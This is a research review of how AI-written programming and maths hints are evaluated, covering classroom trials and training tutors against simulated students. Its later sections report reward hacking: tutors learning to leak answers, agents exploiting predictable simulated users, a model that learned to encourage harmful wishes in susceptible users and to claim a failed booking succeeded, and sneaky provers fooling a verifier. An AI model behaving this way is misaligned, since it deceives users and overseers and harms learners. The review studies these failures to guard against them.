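The 2025 study by Phung and colleagues took place in a four-week Python course for data science. Of the 74 students, 34 requested a total of 158 hints, and they rated 139 of them. Experts approved 105 of the rated hints (76%), while students found 79 helpful (57%). The two groups disagreed on 48 hints, or 34.5%. Those counts give a kappa of about 0.26, so agreement was only modestly better than chance.

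In 37 of the 48 disagreements, the experts approved a hint that the student found unhelpful. The researchers read the students' programs, comments and earlier requests to work out why.

| Probable reason | Hints | Could a simulated student with only the exercise, code and hint reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The student wanted more of the answer | 10 | Sometimes, if the hint is too vague for the model as well |
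| The hint missed the student's actual concern | 8 | No |
| The hint added nothing to earlier hints | 4 | No |
| The hint addressed a small bug in a program that was empty or on the wrong track | 2 | Possibly |
| The hint only pointed out what was missing from unfinished code | 2 | Possibly |
| No clear reason | 11 | Unknown |

Twelve of the 26 explained cases therefore depend on information that isn't in the code. For example, the student with the single-sheet Excel file had explained the problem in a comment, which a simulated student given only the code would never see. Running the simulation more times wouldn't help. A tester can add the comment and the earlier hints to the prompt, but only if the student wrote a comment and the system records both.

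In the 11 disagreements in the other direction, most of the hints were partly wrong, and the students may have fixed their programs using the part that was right. A check that rejects every hint containing an error would have withheld some hints that students valued.

Phung and colleagues then added four criteria to the experts' rubric, including whether a hint addresses the student's concern and whether it adds to earlier hints. With the longer rubric, experts rejected all 16 hints that had failed for reasons other than students wanting more of the answer. Changing the hint-writing prompt produced replacements for all 16 that met the new criteria. But students didn't rate the replacements, and the researchers hadn't yet checked how many of the 68 hints that students and experts both liked would fail the stricter rubric.

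The system used in the course skipped the simulated-student check and delivered every hint it wrote, so this study doesn't directly test simulated students. The check might have stopped some of the 23 hints that both experts and students rejected. It would probably have stopped fewer of the 37 that only students disliked, since it mainly catches wrong explanations.

Students in another run of the course rated a smaller share of hints unhelpful. *Closing the Loop* reports that 71 of the 82 students requested 673 hints and rated 146 of them (22%) unhelpful, compared with 38% in the earlier study. Both percentages include unrated hints in the total. The newer system used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 and included students' comments in the prompt, either of which could explain the improvement. It also offered hints about planning a solution and improving working code. Students rated 26% of the debugging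 hints unhelpful.

Even when a hint is rated unhelpful, a better one may be hard to write. Nine students passed 16 of their questions on to an instructor, whose replies were wrong or insufficient about half the time. The students waited an average of 13.5 hours for a reply, compared with about 20 seconds for an AI hint, and solved only a quarter of the problems while they waited.

### Solving the exercise

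Students' ratings are also a poor guide to which feedback helps them solve exercises. *A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2025) compared compiler messages, unit-test results and AI feedback among over 200 students at two universities. The students rated unit-test results most helpful but performed significantly better with AI feedback.

*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) measured success in a US university course with 215 participating students. When a student's program failed, the software randomly chose one of three responses: a short hint, a test case meant to make the program fail, or only the usual pass-or-fail results. GPT-4o-mini wrote the hints and test cases.

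| Compared with no AI feedback | Odds ratio for eventually solving the exercise | Hazard ratio for solving it on a given submission |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | 2.33 (*p* = 0.004) | 1.09 (*p* = 0.03) |
| Failing test case | 1.22 (*p* = 0.40) | 0.92 (*p* = 0.05) |

An odds ratio of 2.33 means that the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 2.33 times as high with a hint. If half of the students would have solved an exercise without a hint, this implies that 70% would solve it with one, and if 80% would have solved it without a hint, 90% would with one. The paper is therefore wrong to describe students with hints as more than twice as likely to succeed. The hazard ratio means that students with hints were about 9% more likely to succeed on any given submission, so a 20% chance would become roughly 22%.

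The benefit didn't show up on the next submission. Students passed more tests than before on 34.5% of submissions after a hint, 32.7% after a test case and 31.4% after no AI feedback, and these differences could easily be due to chance. This is the classroom result closest to what most simulated tests measure, a single attempt made right after reading the hint. Such tests could miss a benefit that takes several submissions to appear.

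Test cases had weak results partly because only 66% of them were valid. The reference solution also failed another 24%, and the remaining 10% didn't expose any error in the student's program. A course that has a reference solution can catch both problems without a simulated student by running each test case on the reference solution and the student's program before showing it to the student.

Heickal and Lan describe their results as associations, not effects, because only failing submissions triggered feedback. That wouldn't bias a comparison between failing submissions that were randomly assigned different types of feedback, but the main analysis covers whole exercises. If the type of feedback could change between submissions, students who failed more often had more chances to receive each type, so the groups may have differed in ability.

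The study also didn't measure whether students learned anything that carried over to new problems. Between labs, students could do optional exercises that covered the previous lab's material without AI feedback. Comparing the three groups on those exercises would show whether the hints had a lasting benefit.

Mihaylova and colleagues did look at later work, using a final project that students in their course built in steps. On project steps where they got no AI feedback, students solved 95.6% if they had received AI feedback earlier in the same part of the course and 98.1% if they hadn't. However, students chose whether to turn the feedback on. Those who eventually received it had already needed more attempts on project steps they began before their first AI message, with a median of 1.5 compared with 1.0 for students who never received any. Weaker students may have been more likely to ask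 for help, so the lower solve rate isn't good evidence that the feedback did harm.

### Higher practice scores and lower exam scores

Random assignment removes that problem. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

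During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others could also use either GPT Base (an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4) or GPT Tutor. The prompt for GPT Tutor included the correct solution, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. The table shows scores out of 100.

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Difference with GPT Base | +13.7 | −5.4 |
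| Difference with GPT Tutor | +36.1 | −0.4 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores, with a 95% interval from about −2.9 to +2.1 points. Both tools would have looked successful to anyone who measured only practice scores. GPT Tutor's result also shows that preventing a tool from giving away answers may avoid harm without producing any learning.

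Students with GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less, and students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it.

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the loss. GPT Base might have taught students wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked for it directly, or students might have copied answers instead of practising. Two findings suggest copying. GPT Base's logical errors, its most common kind, sharply reduced practice scores but had little effect on scores on the matching exam problems, and the most common student message was "What is the answer?" A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would raise practice scores further but would not discourage copying.

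The exam came immediately after practice, so the trial doesn't show whether the loss lasted. The risk also extends beyond schoolchildren. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) recounts a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which found that software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without the assistant.

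### Trials that found gains without the AI

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in their own experiment. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. In half of the sessions, students could use any AI tool, and the researchers supplied a ChatGPT account. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About a week later, on new questions, they were still 5.1 points ahead of the others, whose average had fallen to 49.5%. Both differences equal 0.27 standard deviations.

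Students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for up to about a third of the immediate gain. As in the Turkish trial, students' impressions were misleading, but in the opposite direction. The AI group knew more than the control group but didn't rate its own knowledge any higher.

How students used the AI seems to have mattered. About half of those who used it asked mainly for explanations, and about a third had it do the work. While they had access to AI, the students who had it do the work wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were only 0.02 better. Students who asked for explanations kept more of their gain on the knowledge test, at 0.29 standard deviations compared with 0.19. But students chose how to use the AI, so the difference may have come from the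 students rather than from how they used it.

Contractor and Reyes also summarise a ten-session trial from 2023, in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python with or without OpenAI's Codex. The table shows its effects alongside those of the other two trials, all in standard deviations.

| | With the AI | Alone, soon afterwards | Alone, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +0.48 | −0.19 | Not measured |
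| GPT Tutor | +1.26 | −0.01 | Not measured |
| Codex for beginners | +1.67 | −0.05 | +0.41 |
| Any AI tool, undergraduates | +0.17 | +0.27 | +0.27 |

The smallest effect on assisted work came with the largest immediate gain in unassisted work. The tasks and students differed, so this isn't evidence that less help produces more learning, but the effect on assisted work can't be used to predict the gain in unassisted work. An immediate test may not predict a delayed one either. The Codex group's gain of 0.41 appeared a week after a test that had shown no difference, although with 69 learners it was only marginally significant, and it was on one type of task, modifying existing code.

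*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in five UK secondary schools that measured both learning and finishing the exercise within the same lessons. Google and the maths platform Eedi randomly gave 165 students either prewritten hints or a chat with a tutor after a wrong answer. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM wrote.

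| Help after a wrong answer | Same question again | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint for that mistake | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the repeated question, supervised LearnLM beat the prewritten hints by 27.6 points. On the next topic, where students answered before receiving any new help, its lead was 10 points. Some loss is natural because the next topic builds on the previous one but isn't the same. Its lead over human tutors grew from 1.8 points to 5.5. The 5.5-point lead is uncertain (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), but a test that stopped at the repeated question would have missed it.

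The 65.4% is also a useful benchmark for simulated students. In Do and colleagues' test, five of the seven models corrected at least 95% of their wrong answers to Eedi questions after feedback on the right misconception. Real students given a hint written for their mistake succeeded much less often, though their questions and feedback were different.

Gains have also appeared in longer and larger trials. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Teachers in one group used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, and their students' results improved by 0.258 standard deviations compared with normal teaching. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a trial with 770 high-school students in a five-month Python course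 in Taipei. Students did 0.15 standard deviations better on a written exam without AI if software had matched the difficulty of their practice problems to them. Every student had the same AI tutor, so the gain came from the choice of problems.

Fewer trials have tested written hints on their own. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people maths help written by ChatGPT, maths help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, but the two helped groups didn't differ reliably.

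Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations across 13 randomised experiments. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review of AI in maths learning updated every two months, reports an average of 0.52 across 37 studies in its November version. The harm in the Turkish trial is therefore not typical. But a developer can't predict the effect of a particular hint from either average, since the 13 experiments include both the loss with GPT Base and gains of over 0.3.

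### A measurement plan

Researchers can use a simulated student to screen out bad hints before anyone sees them. They then need three measurements with real students to tell whether the hints help people learn or only help them finish the exercise.

1. Success with help. Record whether each student solves the exercise within a fixed number of submissions, and whether the student opened the hint. The comparison group should get the usual test results without a hint.

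2. Success on a new problem without help, straight afterwards. The problem should need the same method but have different details, like the exam problems in the Turkish trial. The hint writer must never see it. In *StudentBench* (2026), which found equivalent gains from an hour of AI or human tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, the tutors saw students' mistakes on the first test but none of the questions on the second.

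3. A delayed test without help, at least a week later and with new questions. Attendance is the main difficulty. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both, and 96.7% came back.

Everyone should take the later tests, including students who never solved the original exercise. Suppose a hint helps some weaker students finish the exercise. If only students who finished take the later tests, the hint group will contain more weak students than the comparison group, and a useful hint could look harmful.

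Students also need to stay in one condition long enough for a difference in learning to build up. If the software picks a new type of feedback for every exercise, a final exam can't show which type worked. One solution is to assign conditions by skill, so that half the students get hints on loops and none on lists, and the other half get the reverse. The delayed test then covers both skills. Every student gets some hints, but practice on one skill may help with the other and make the difference between conditions look smaller.

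The number of students needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, is roughly

*n* = 16 × (1 − *r*²)/*d*²,

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between a test taken beforehand and the final one. For the average gain of 0.18, this gives about 490 students per group without a test beforehand and about 250 with one that has a correlation of 0.7. Assigning whole classes takes more, because classmates' results tend to be similar.

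By the same formula, a study with about 105 students per group and no earlier test would detect a true effect of 0.27 only about half the time. Contractor and Reyes' experiment was about that size, though their adjustments for students' backgrounds will have helped somewhat. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so the lasting gain may be smaller than reported.

A teacher with a single class of 30 can't measure an effect of this size. The teacher can still see whether students open the hints, which ones they find confusing and roughly how often they finish. To get evidence about learning, the teacher would have to pool results with other classes or repeat the same comparison over several years, keeping the hints unchanged throughout.

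## Training a model to satisfy a simulated user

A developer can also use a simulated user's success as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that a hint-writing model learns to produce more hints like the ones that worked. This training requires far more conversations than any school could supply.

When a model is trained to write hints for a simulated student, it can learn from the simulator's errors, which in a test would only make the score wrong. If the simulated student succeeds whenever a hint contains the answer, the model learns to include the answer more often, even though nobody asked for that.

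### How selection finds a simulator's errors

In a made-up example, a model writes three kinds of hint:

| Kind of hint | Share of hints | Simulated student solves the exercise | Real students later solve a similar one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Clear | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Gives the answer away | 2% | 95% | 20% |

On average, the simulated student succeeds 46% of the time and real students 44%, so a validation study would find the simulator almost perfect. Suppose the developer has the model write *n* hints for each exercise and keeps the one with the highest simulated success rate. The chance that at least one hint gives the answer away is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and if any do, the developer will keep one of them.

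| Hints written per exercise | Chosen hint gives the answer away | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 46% | 44% |
| 4 | 8% | 61% | 55% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% | 49% |
| 64 | 73% | 85% | 31% |
| 256 | 99% | 95% | 20% |

A little selection helps, because it mostly replaces vague hints with clear ones. With more selection, simulated success keeps rising while real success falls below where it started. Running the simulated student more often on each hint wouldn't help, since the example already assumes the developer knows every simulated success rate exactly.

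*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which one model supplied the proxy reward during training and a fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges. The gold score rose and then fell as the trained model moved further from its starting point. The relationship between the proxy and gold scores was similar for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of *n* outputs, so the made-up example is a reasonable guide to both. Larger models gained less from the optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount.

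### Tutors that learn to give answers away

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, in maths. They used 10,000 problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time, and simulated eight conversations for each. After a conversation, the student attempted the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in its prompt. The reward was

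reward = *S* + λ(*A* − 1),

where *S* is the share of correct attempts and *A* is 1 if every check by a judge model accepted the conversation and 0 otherwise. The judge looked for leaked answers and unhelpful tutoring. The researchers chose the penalty λ.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
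| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled the leak rate and produced the largest simulated benefit of any trained version. Tutors with a low penalty also partially leaked answers, for example by reducing the problem to "2+3=?".

Under this formula, a tutor that leaks and gets caught earns at most 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, leaking still earns more than honest tutoring whenever honest tutoring would leave the student below a 50% success rate. With λ = 1 or more, a leak the judge catches can't earn more. Yet the tutor trained with λ = 1 leaked in 18.4% of the test conversations. A different model judged those conversations, so the training judge had probably missed some leaks of this kind. The leak rate doesn't fall steadily as the penalty rises, which suggests chance differences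 between training runs explain part of the variation.

The penalty improved the tutoring by one independent measure, though no real students took part. On a benchmark, a scoring model rated the untrained tutor's replies above those of human teachers in 37% of cases, compared with 39% for the λ = 0 tutor and 57% for the λ = 1.25 tutor.

### Hiding the tutor's words during the test

A natural remedy is to reward success on a new problem, without the tutor's help. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried this with the same student model. After the conversation, the student attempts a variant of the problem with different numbers or a new story. The software replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder, so the student can reread only its own messages. The reward is based on

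gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before),

so a rise from 40% to 55% counts as 0.25. A judge model also checks that the tutor made no errors and didn't hand over the solution. If the tutor fails either check, it receives a fixed penalty whatever the student achieves.

The researchers then removed parts of the method, using a small tutor with 4 billion parameters:

| Training method | Simulated gain on a new problem | Conversations that handed over the solution |
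|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| No penalty for errors or handing over solutions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Reward based on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% |

The simulated student did about equally well in all three cases. Using a new problem and hiding the tutor's messages stopped leaks from raising the reward, but didn't make them lower it, so training didn't discourage leaking. The student can copy a solution into its own messages and reread it during the test, which may be why leaking didn't lower its score. In a fourth version, which left the tutor's messages visible, the tutor gave away the solution in only 13% of conversations, but 40% of conversations hit a length limit, so that figure isn't comparable with the others. Each version was trained only once.

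Training can also remove good teaching that the simulation doesn't reward. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter tutor, training raised requests for the student to justify an answer from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves and cut explanations from 18.5% to 3.9%. But the tutor stopped setting independent work altogether. Gradually withdrawing help helps students over many problems, and each simulated conversation covered just one. Encouragement stayed at about 2% because the reward didn't include it.

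Leak rates from different studies aren't comparable either. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 29.3% of conversations in the 2025 study and 93% in this one. Macina and colleagues counted a tutor as handing over the solution if it left only trivial work, and the prompts and judges also differed. A developer who quotes a leak rate should say what counted as a leak and which model judged it. This study also had no real students.

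### Rewarding a correct next answer

A tutor can also raise a simulated student's success by asking easier questions. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a model that predicts whether a student's next answer will be correct. They collected possible tutor messages from human tutors and three language models, and scored each one as

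score = λ*y* + (1 − λ)*r*,

where *y* is the predicted chance of a correct answer and *r* is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.5, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Teaching score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 6.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 43% | 7.20 |
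| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 65% | 9.37 |

In one problem, strawberries cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. The human tutor mentioned the cost and told the student to try again, which had a predicted success rate of 33%. The trained model asked "how much is $50 divided by 2?", which had a predicted success rate of 84%. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but it can also leave the student only arithmetic to do, and a reward for the next answer can't distinguish between these cases. The instruction to withhold the final answer doesn't prevent this, because the model's question doesn't reveal that answer.

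The improvement from 43% to 65% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model supplied the reward and measured the result. Given one correct and one incorrect response, that model ranks the correct one as more likely 76% of the time. But this accuracy was measured on a dataset in which GPT-3.5 played the students, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the model is for children.

Two university students compared the tutors on 50 conversation turns. On average, they ranked the trained model's messages as the most likely to lead to a correct answer. But their rankings hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06), so they do little to confirm the prediction. Scarlatos and colleagues name the lack of real students as their main limitation. Yang and colleagues did have players rate their chess tutor's advice, but they didn't measure whether it improved anyone's chess.

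### People's reactions to trained assistants

The best evidence that this kind of training can help people comes from writing assistants. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play a user with a goal, such as getting help with a document. For each possible reply, they simulated the next few turns and rewarded the reply by how well the conversation went. The reward combined task success with a judge model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for making the user read and write too much. A clarifying question gets no reward by itself, but it can score well if the user's answer leads to a better result.

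In simulated tests, the best trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B did 18.5% better on the tasks, in relative terms, than the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions. In maths, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The researchers then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the model with the special prompt, or the trained model. Each person exchanged at least eight turns with the assistant.

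| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10 | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

People also finished 10.4% faster with the trained model than with the original. The paper's headline figure, a 17.6% rise in satisfaction, equals the difference in the first row. If the participants were split evenly, the standard error is about 8.5 points, or about half the difference. The figure is based on people's opinions of their own documents, with no outside judgement of quality.

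Training with a simulated user can produce an assistant that people prefer, but this experiment doesn't show how much the simulator's realism matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested that. The researchers trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same method and judges, and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after training on real people's messages to chatbots. In each turn of a conversation, 283 participants saw two assistants' replies side by side and chose one.

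| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with simulator based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator (score out of 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Simulator based on real messages (score out of 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Simulator based on newer messages (score out of 100) | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (chose it over the untrained assistant) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

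The assistant trained with a role-playing simulator improved by 20 points when tested with that same simulator. People liked it no better than the untrained assistant (the 95% interval for how often they preferred it was 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator.

The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing simulator but nearly 10 points apart with the others, so testing on an unfamiliar simulator would have identified the better one. But that test would still have shown a 12-point improvement for the role-play-trained assistant that people didn't notice. One likely reason is that the same judge models produced both these scores and the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to write what those judges score highly. On a benchmark with different judges, the role-play-trained assistant beat the untrained one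 only 55.4% of the time, which is closer to people's judgments.

A stronger role-playing model didn't reliably help on that benchmark, but a larger simulator based on real messages did. Giving the role-player a personality and an opening message from a real user helped somewhat, but it still did worse than the simulator based on real messages. The difference between simulators was largest for creative writing and not statistically reliable for maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the conversation. Hints about code fall somewhere between the two, so it is unclear how far these results apply to them.

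Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing simulator, but their participants did notice an improvement. They used a larger assistant, a different simulator and a reward that included success on the task. Any of these could explain why the results differ.

### Exploiting a predictable user

A simulator that varies little is easier to exploit. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training agents to carry out tasks for a simulated user, and calls this exploitation user-simulator hacking. When the simulator ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its replies nearly the same every time, the agent earned a higher reward, and sooner. It kept doing well with that simulator but got worse when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user. A more varied simulator reduced the problem.

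Agents can exploit the same behaviors that make simulated users unrealistic. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user that agrees with the agent's mistakes, which lets the agent earn approval without finishing the task. Likewise, training with customers as forgiving as the simulated ones in the study by Zhou and colleagues gives an agent little incentive to avoid errors.

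More realistic behaviour seems to help here too. *MIMESIS* (2026) introduces a simulator trained on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic user behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, whichever of nine unfamiliar models played the user. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't just learned the habits of one simulator. But all nine users were models, and Suh and colleagues' experiment shows that an improvement with unfamiliar simulators can be larger than the improvement people notice.

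### Treating susceptible users differently

An average over all users can hide what a model has learned to do with a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about personal problems. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved when the model encouraged a harmful wish. Even when these made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

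General tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on these tests but did little to change the behaviour. Using a judge model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though not always. In a booking task, the model trained without the filter learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded, while the model trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

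The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward bad advice. It does show that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit such people if they exist. For evidence about real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. That study involved factual and coding questions, and did not test whether a model singles out susceptible individuals.

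The same thing could happen with hints. If 2% of simulated students accept only the full answer, a tutor could learn to give it only to those students. Its overall leak rate would be 2%, which most developers would consider excellent. They would see the problem only by measuring leaks separately for each type of student.

### Solutions that a small model can check

In one case, training to satisfy a small model did make text easier for people to use, but the training also included attempts to fool that model. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a large model only to get school maths problems right. Its answers improved, but its solutions became harder for people to check, and some were eventually unreadable.

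They then added a verifier, a much smaller model that predicts whether a solution is correct. They trained the large model, or prover, to convince the verifier with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier that also learned from earlier rounds' solutions, including those that had fooled the previous verifier.

The researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. People judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from the original model, and more of them were correct. However, the model still got fewer problems right than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

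Rewarding the model only for convincing the verifier worked much less well. Within a round, the share of correct solutions could fall below 20%, the same pattern as in the made-up example with hints. Retraining the verifier generally delayed this drop but didn't clearly improve people's judgements. That comparison comes from a pilot study with ten people and known design flaws, so it is weak evidence that convincing solutions don't help.

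Training also worked better when the verifier was smaller than the prover, but not too small. With a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. This resembles choosing a simulated student weak enough to need the hint but strong enough to use it.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. This kept the original accuracy, but the researchers left testing with people to future work. In the 2024 study, people only judged whether a solution was right, so it didn't test whether they could solve the next problem themselves. The method also requires training problems with known answers.

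### Safeguards during and after training

Testers should keep at least one simulator out of training, preferably one built on a different developer's model. The same goes for the judge. They also shouldn't use the reserved simulator to choose among dozens of training runs, because the highest-scoring run may be the one that happens to exploit that simulator.

Training with several simulators makes it harder to exploit the habits of any one of them, but it doesn't help with errors they all share. Nearly every model can copy an answer from a hint, so adding more simulated students won't discourage leaks. The reward should include a separate penalty for leaks, large enough that leaking never increases the total reward. The developer should also read a sample of conversations, since the judge may miss partial leaks.

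People have to test the trained model, even if the simulator passed a comparison with people before training. In the made-up example, the simulator was within 2 points of real students at the start and 75 points too high at the end, although neither the simulator nor the students had changed. Saving versions from several stages of training and testing more than one is also worthwhile, because the version with the highest simulated success may come well after the one that helps people most.

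A preference test like the one by Suh and colleagues can be fairly small. If people choose the trained assistant 58% of the time, about 300 independent choices give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. The test needs somewhat more choices if each person makes several. But preference is the wrong outcome for judging a tutor, because a tutor should help students solve later problems alone. None of the three maths-tutoring studies measured that with real students, so it is still unknown whether training on a simulated student's success produces a tutor that teaches real students more.
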